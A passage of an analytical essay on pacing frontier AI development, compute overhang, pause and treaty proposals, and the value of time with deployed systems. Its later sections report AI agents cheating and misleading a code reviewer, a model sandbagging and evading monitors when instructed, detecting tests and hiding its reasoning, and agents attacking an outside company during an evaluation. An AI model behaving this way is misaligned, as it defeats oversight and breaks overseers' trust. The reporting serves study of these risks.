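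With Larsen and Dean's example of 64 per cent and a cap of 15 per cent, this is a factor of about 4.3, roughly as much as training runs would have grown in a year at the old rate. A company that already uses half its compute to serve customers has less to move back, so its factor would be at most 3.3.

This factor stays the same however long the cap lasts. As the company buys more chips, 15 per cent of its total grows too, so research continues to speed up from a lower starting point. By contrast, if training runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a fixed limit on their size leaves room for a 16-fold jump after two years and a jump of more than a thousandfold after five. A cap on the share of compute is therefore much less likely to create a large training overhang, though it only slows progress.

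Pacing does less to limit the number of copies. A one-year delay gives the stock of chips time to grow 3.3-fold, and in Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a company's chips that serve customers also grows 2.7-fold. Almost nine times as many chips are then already running AI for customers when the next system arrives, so the company can load it onto them without interrupting its research. People would at least have had an extra year with slightly weaker systems running on the same chips. That is a much more gradual change than the one defenders of early deployment usually warn about, in which powerful AI suddenly starts running on chips that were doing something else.

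The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposed stricter shares. Companies would use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Returning from 5 per cent to 64 per cent would increase that last share nearly thirteenfold. For a temporary pause, the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could then not train frontier models, but their staff could still make existing models cheaper to run. Companies might also generate a large amount of training data before the pause and use it afterwards.

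The same post contains the clearest concession to the fifth premise from people who want a slowdown. An international agreement could last for years or decades, and if it collapsed, the chips that nobody had used for capabilities research would be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff. Without preparation, governments that didn't trust each other might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, which would leave an overhang. The AI Futures Project has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that the chips would not outlast the agreement. It considers this less important for a slowdown within one country, which could hardly last long enough for so much unused compute to build up.

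### Waiting periods or a pause

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its future models.

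This also separates deploying from advancing, because the company could sell the new model during the waiting period. Customers might therefore use it before the company's own AI researchers did. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. At the recent rate of chip building, the stock of chips would grow by about a fifth in two months and about two thirds in five. So the waiting period would add little to the overhang, but it would not gain much time either.

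The two also disagree about halting AI development. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing. An overhang matters more for Lifland's plan, because if negotiations failed, the pause would end just when the government was under pressure to speed up.

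### Decades of waiting with the chips still running

The longest proposed wait is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban the largest training runs, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models and the chips that run them. Inspectors would find existing chips, track new ones and check what the chips were being used for. Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

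The treaty would also restrict research, to prevent an overhang from better algorithms. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If this continued for ten years, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve as much as one of almost 6 × 10²⁸ does today, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues worry that home computers would eventually become dangerous. They add that a single discovery can bring sudden progress, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to around two years of progress at the usual rate.

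Scher and colleagues admit that keeping existing chips is a weakness of the agreement. A country that broke it might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them, rebuilding the necessary hardware might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because people would lose less and might accept it, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to address the added risk.

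Their plan therefore depends on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. Chips can accumulate for years without much danger as long as nobody has such a system to run on them. Once somebody does, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive inspection. If a developer has already built a near-AGI system, the treaty would come too late to avoid that inspection. The fifth premise is a serious objection to the treaty only if enforcement fails before researchers know how to build such systems safely.

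In the autumn's debate, Thompson (2026) used "overhang" with almost the opposite implication. In *Frontier Overhangs*, it means the gap that opens when models improve faster than people and companies put them to use. This kind of overhang shrinks during a slowdown, because customers have time to catch up. Thompson accepted that safety concerns motivated the calls for pacing, but pointed out that pacing would also solve some business problems for the companies proposing it. He gave no reason to think that it would reduce the stock of chips or the size of a later training run.

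### Rivals outside the limit

Hardware can be much scarcer in one country than in another. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries had the same near-AGI system on the same day, the US could run about nine times as many copies. With chip stocks growing 3.3-fold a year in both countries, China would need almost two years before it could run as many copies as the US could on the first day. If the US waits, it therefore adds to its own overhang, while China could still run relatively few copies of the same system.

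Parrack concludes that the US has enough of a lead in compute to pace its AI development. If China put half of its compute into research, the US could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left for running AI. More compute also speeds up research, but much less than proportionally. A leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

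Chinese developers also depend on American progress. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that they were six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concluded that limiting American companies' compute or methods would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies instead delayed releases, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy, so the gap might stay the same or grow.

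Governments can also try to make a rival's hardware scarcer. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. Rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It is unclear whether officials will enforce the rule, but if they do, it could prolong scarcity in China while the American stock of chips keeps growing.

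Rivals matter most when one country slows down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely, and reassures critics that the US could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. But sudden reversals of this kind make a training overhang dangerous. If the American government had capped capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute, it could then let companies increase that research about fourfold, as fast as they could take chips back from their customers. Fear of China would discourage the government from raising the cap gradually.

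## Whether time with deployed systems is worth more than time before them

Early deployment exchanges one kind of time for another. People get fewer months to prepare before takeoff and, if Altman's 2023 argument is right, more months during it, when they can work with near-AGI systems. The sixth premise is that they gain by the exchange, which is true if:

**months gained during takeoff × value of each > months lost before takeoff × value of each**

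In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's strategy, one participant used a hypothetical six-month pause to estimate how time with current systems trades off against time with later ones. The pause would give people six more months with the systems of the day, but chips would keep improving in the meantime. If hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress, developers would recover half of the lost progress afterwards, so people would have three fewer months with the stronger systems that come later. Not pausing therefore trades six months now for three months later, which is worthwhile only if a later month is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one.

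The factor of two comes from the guess that developers would recover half. If they recover a share c of the lost progress, a later month has to be worth more than 1 / c earlier ones:

| Share of lost progress recovered after a six-month pause | Later months gained by not pausing | Value a later month needs, if an earlier one is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | more than 1 |
| 95 per cent | 5.7 | more than 1.05 |
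| Half | 3 | more than 2 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | more than 4 |
| None | 0 | no value is enough |

Lifland's estimate for postponing a single training run was about 95 per cent, which gives defenders of early deployment an easy argument against that kind of delay. The argument doesn't apply to a slowdown that developers can't make up for later.

Early deployment also adds no months with near-AGI systems if takeoff lasts equally long whenever it starts, however much more those months are worth than earlier ones. It could even reduce their number, since using AI for AI research shortened takeoff from twelve years to five in Davidson's model. If the chance of gaining three months is one in three, and the gain is otherwise zero, the expected gain is one month. A month with these systems then has to be worth more than six earlier months for early deployment to be worthwhile.

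Another participant in the discussion compared two worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and AI is very hard to make safe, so humanity's chance of survival is 1 per cent if companies hold back and zero if they hurry. In the other, overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5 per cent to 50. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives an average chance of 25 per cent and holding back gives 3. But this result depends on survival being very unlikely in the first world even if companies hold back. If holding back gave a chance above 45 per cent there, it would be the better policy.

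### Why a later month may be worth more

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave two main reasons to expect more from safety work during a slow takeoff. Researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps leading to hundreds of times as much work as before. If "several" means three and "hundreds" means one hundred, a month of takeoff would produce 300 times as much useful safety work as an earlier month, compared with the factor of two in the example.

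However, a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress by less than a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, because a second team that repeats the first team's discoveries adds little. Even if that increase made progress only ten times faster, a month of takeoff would still be worth thirty earlier months. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord were comparing slow takeoffs with fast ones, and didn't claim that starting sooner makes takeoff slow.

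Governments may also make better use of later months, because they often write rules in response to events. But extra months help mainly when they give a government enough time to pass a law. If that takes eighteen months, lengthening takeoff from six months to nine wouldn't help, but lengthening it from sixteen to nineteen could be decisive.

Public concern doesn't automatically produce rules either. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but that companies keep going because none wants to slow down first. Companies with products to sell also have a reason to resist regulation. In the 2023 discussion, one participant cited a TIME report that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act and that some of its amendments ended up in the law. Another replied that OpenAI had mainly argued, reasonably, that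 GPT-3 and an image generator were not high-risk.

Finally, people learn to use AI and defend themselves against it through experience. A bank that has dealt with one wave of AI-assisted fraud is better prepared for the next, as long as the next is not too different.

The value of three extra months probably depends on how long takeoff would otherwise last. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future. By that estimate, adding three months to a three-month period would be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent, while adding them to a five-year period would be worth less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Someone else expected people to build superintelligence before they understood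 it, in which case there would be no such period to lengthen.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems may also do some of the safety work themselves. Defenders of early deployment often hope that each generation of AI will help align the next, or get it to behave as its developers intend. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported one of the most detailed tests of this idea so far in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They worked on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

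For each failure, they set five AI agents to work in parallel on a small downloadable model with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

1. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A second AI system read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
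4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
5. All five agents could see the result and build on it in their next attempts, for up to 48 hours.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. They also improved results for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

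For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the results.

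They then tried an experiment closer to what defenders hope for. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on known, measurable failures. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also supports this, since its agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. But such agents can't improve a score for a failure nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They expect some dangerous failures to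 appear only in work lasting days. This makes each experiment slow, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research will contain systematic mistakes that people miss. Training favours outputs that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones they are least likely to catch. These errors may also be unlike human ones, and agents with the same weights may all make them. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers a partial reply, which is that agents could run many experiments on better ways to check AI research, including ways to detect deliberate sabotage. This helps only if people can tell whether the new checks work.

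Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* expresses cautious optimism that monitoring caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

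Scarcity makes this kind of help more expensive. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. With the $2,000-an-hour system from the earlier examples, the same work would have cost $480,000 for each failure. The instances that are easiest to supervise are the most expensive to use for the research that is supposed to make later months valuable.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

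Soares objects that some alignment research takes a long time however many people work on it. In his toy model of 1,000 person-years of work, 900 can be split into five-year projects that run at the same time, given enough researchers. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each because every step depends on the one before.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody brings it forward by two years, the long projects can't be finished, even if the extra interest in AI means that all 900 years of other work get done. In this model, losing the first twelve months does no harm but losing any more means failure, so months don't have a fixed value and the inequality above is misleading.

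Soares thinks observing how current models behave is mostly work that many people can do in parallel, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is not. His examples of slow conceptual work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He argues that a field sometimes needs a new generation that has learned the old framework but isn't attached to it. *If Anyone Builds It* cites this argument in its reply about hardware overhang and adds that growing more AI systems sooner does not teach anyone how to make them care about what their developers want.

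One reader replied that the examples come from theory and that engineering is much easier to divide up, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. A defender of Soares's position answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Another reader hoped that practical methods would be good enough for roughly human-level AI, which could then help find methods for stronger systems, as long as the methods always stayed ahead of the systems.

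Fast AI researchers could also speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If they thought ten times as fast as people and could do the conceptual work, they could do 25 years of human work in two and a half. But original conceptual work may be among the last things that AI learns to do, and the first near-AGI systems may be slow.

Soares's argument is less useful for choosing between a short delay and none. If the slow work takes 25 years and developers could build a near-AGI system within five, a pause of six months or two years would not leave enough time to finish the work. The argument then supports a decades-long ban like the one MIRI has proposed. In the toy model, a short delay matters only if the work is almost finished when AGI arrives.

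### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

MIRI's other objection would remain even if nothing had to happen in sequence. In a text that a reader quotes in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MIRI argues that researchers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but need them to work afterwards. It compares this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. In the town he knows that people are watching and can still remove him, so his good behaviour there proves little about how he would rule a country.

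An alignment researcher replied in the same discussion that no such leap is likely, because companies will give AI systems more responsibility in many small steps. A system that still makes mistakes would have to hide its intentions perfectly at each step, so he expected to see increasingly large failures, although people might explain them away. Critics answered that a sensible AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and that fixing every observed failure doesn't prove there are no others. Another reply was that methods can still work in a new setting, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

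MIRI also expects sudden change because humans rose rapidly. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that this is a poor guide to AI. Humans advanced quickly once they could pass knowledge from one generation to the next, which evolution had hardly allowed before. AI training doesn't throw away what a system has learned in the same way, so it has no equivalent barrier to remove. If that is right, lessons are more likely to carry over, but the point about the mock dictator would still stand. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

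OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave both sides some evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring.

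Developers have relied heavily on that reasoning. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers described it in a 2025 paper as a valuable but fragile way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Safety experts worried that other companies would copy Astra's design and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

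Tests of behaviour are also becoming less informative. Rodriguez reports that about half the time Astra detected it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe.

These findings suggest that a later month of research isn't always worth more than an earlier one. Researchers have a more relevant system to study, but they may learn less from each test of it, and experience with models whose reasoning is readable may be of little use for models that reason in another way. But researchers noticed the problem while Astra still fell well short of MIRI's second period, the kind of visible warning the alignment researcher expected.

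### What needed public release

Developers could have learned most of this without selling anything. Chen and colleagues ran their agents inside a research project. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

| Lesson | Where it came from | Public release needed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can reduce known alignment failures | Research experiments | No |
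| A newer model's reasoning is harder to monitor | The developer's own tests | No |
| Agents can attack outside companies during an evaluation | Internal use | No |
| How a model handles the difficult requests that users really make | Customers' requests | Yes |
| How workers, companies and criminals change their behaviour | Use throughout society | Yes |

The division isn't exact. The agents worked on small models that other companies had published and used benchmarks that outside researchers had built. OpenAI tested Astra on challenging requests, some taken from real use and some invented by its testers, and found that Astra handled them more safely than its predecessor did. The real requests could only have come from people using earlier public models, but those models didn't have to be near-AGI systems.

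Safety changes don't depend on release either. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does internally, and an alignment test required before internal use. It also extended monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant compute. OpenAI linked many of these changes to the model's hacking ability, so it is unclear how much the Hugging Face attack two months earlier contributed to them. OpenAI's earlier internal trial of a model for very long tasks is clearer evidence, because it led directly to new tests.

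For safety research, the valuable months can begin once a system exists, before its public release. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) similarly recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment in many of the cases he models, but for different reasons. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, but 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it then increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

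In this model, waiting does harm because about 170,000 people die every day, or some 5 million a month. The simple exchange of months leaves these deaths out. The best delay is longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress, and shorter when progress is either very fast or so slow that waiting achieves little. Bostrom showed in earlier work that counting future generations could justify much longer delays, since extinction would mean losing far more than the lives of people alive today.

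A pause between building a system and releasing it also lets chips accumulate, though in six months their number would less than double.
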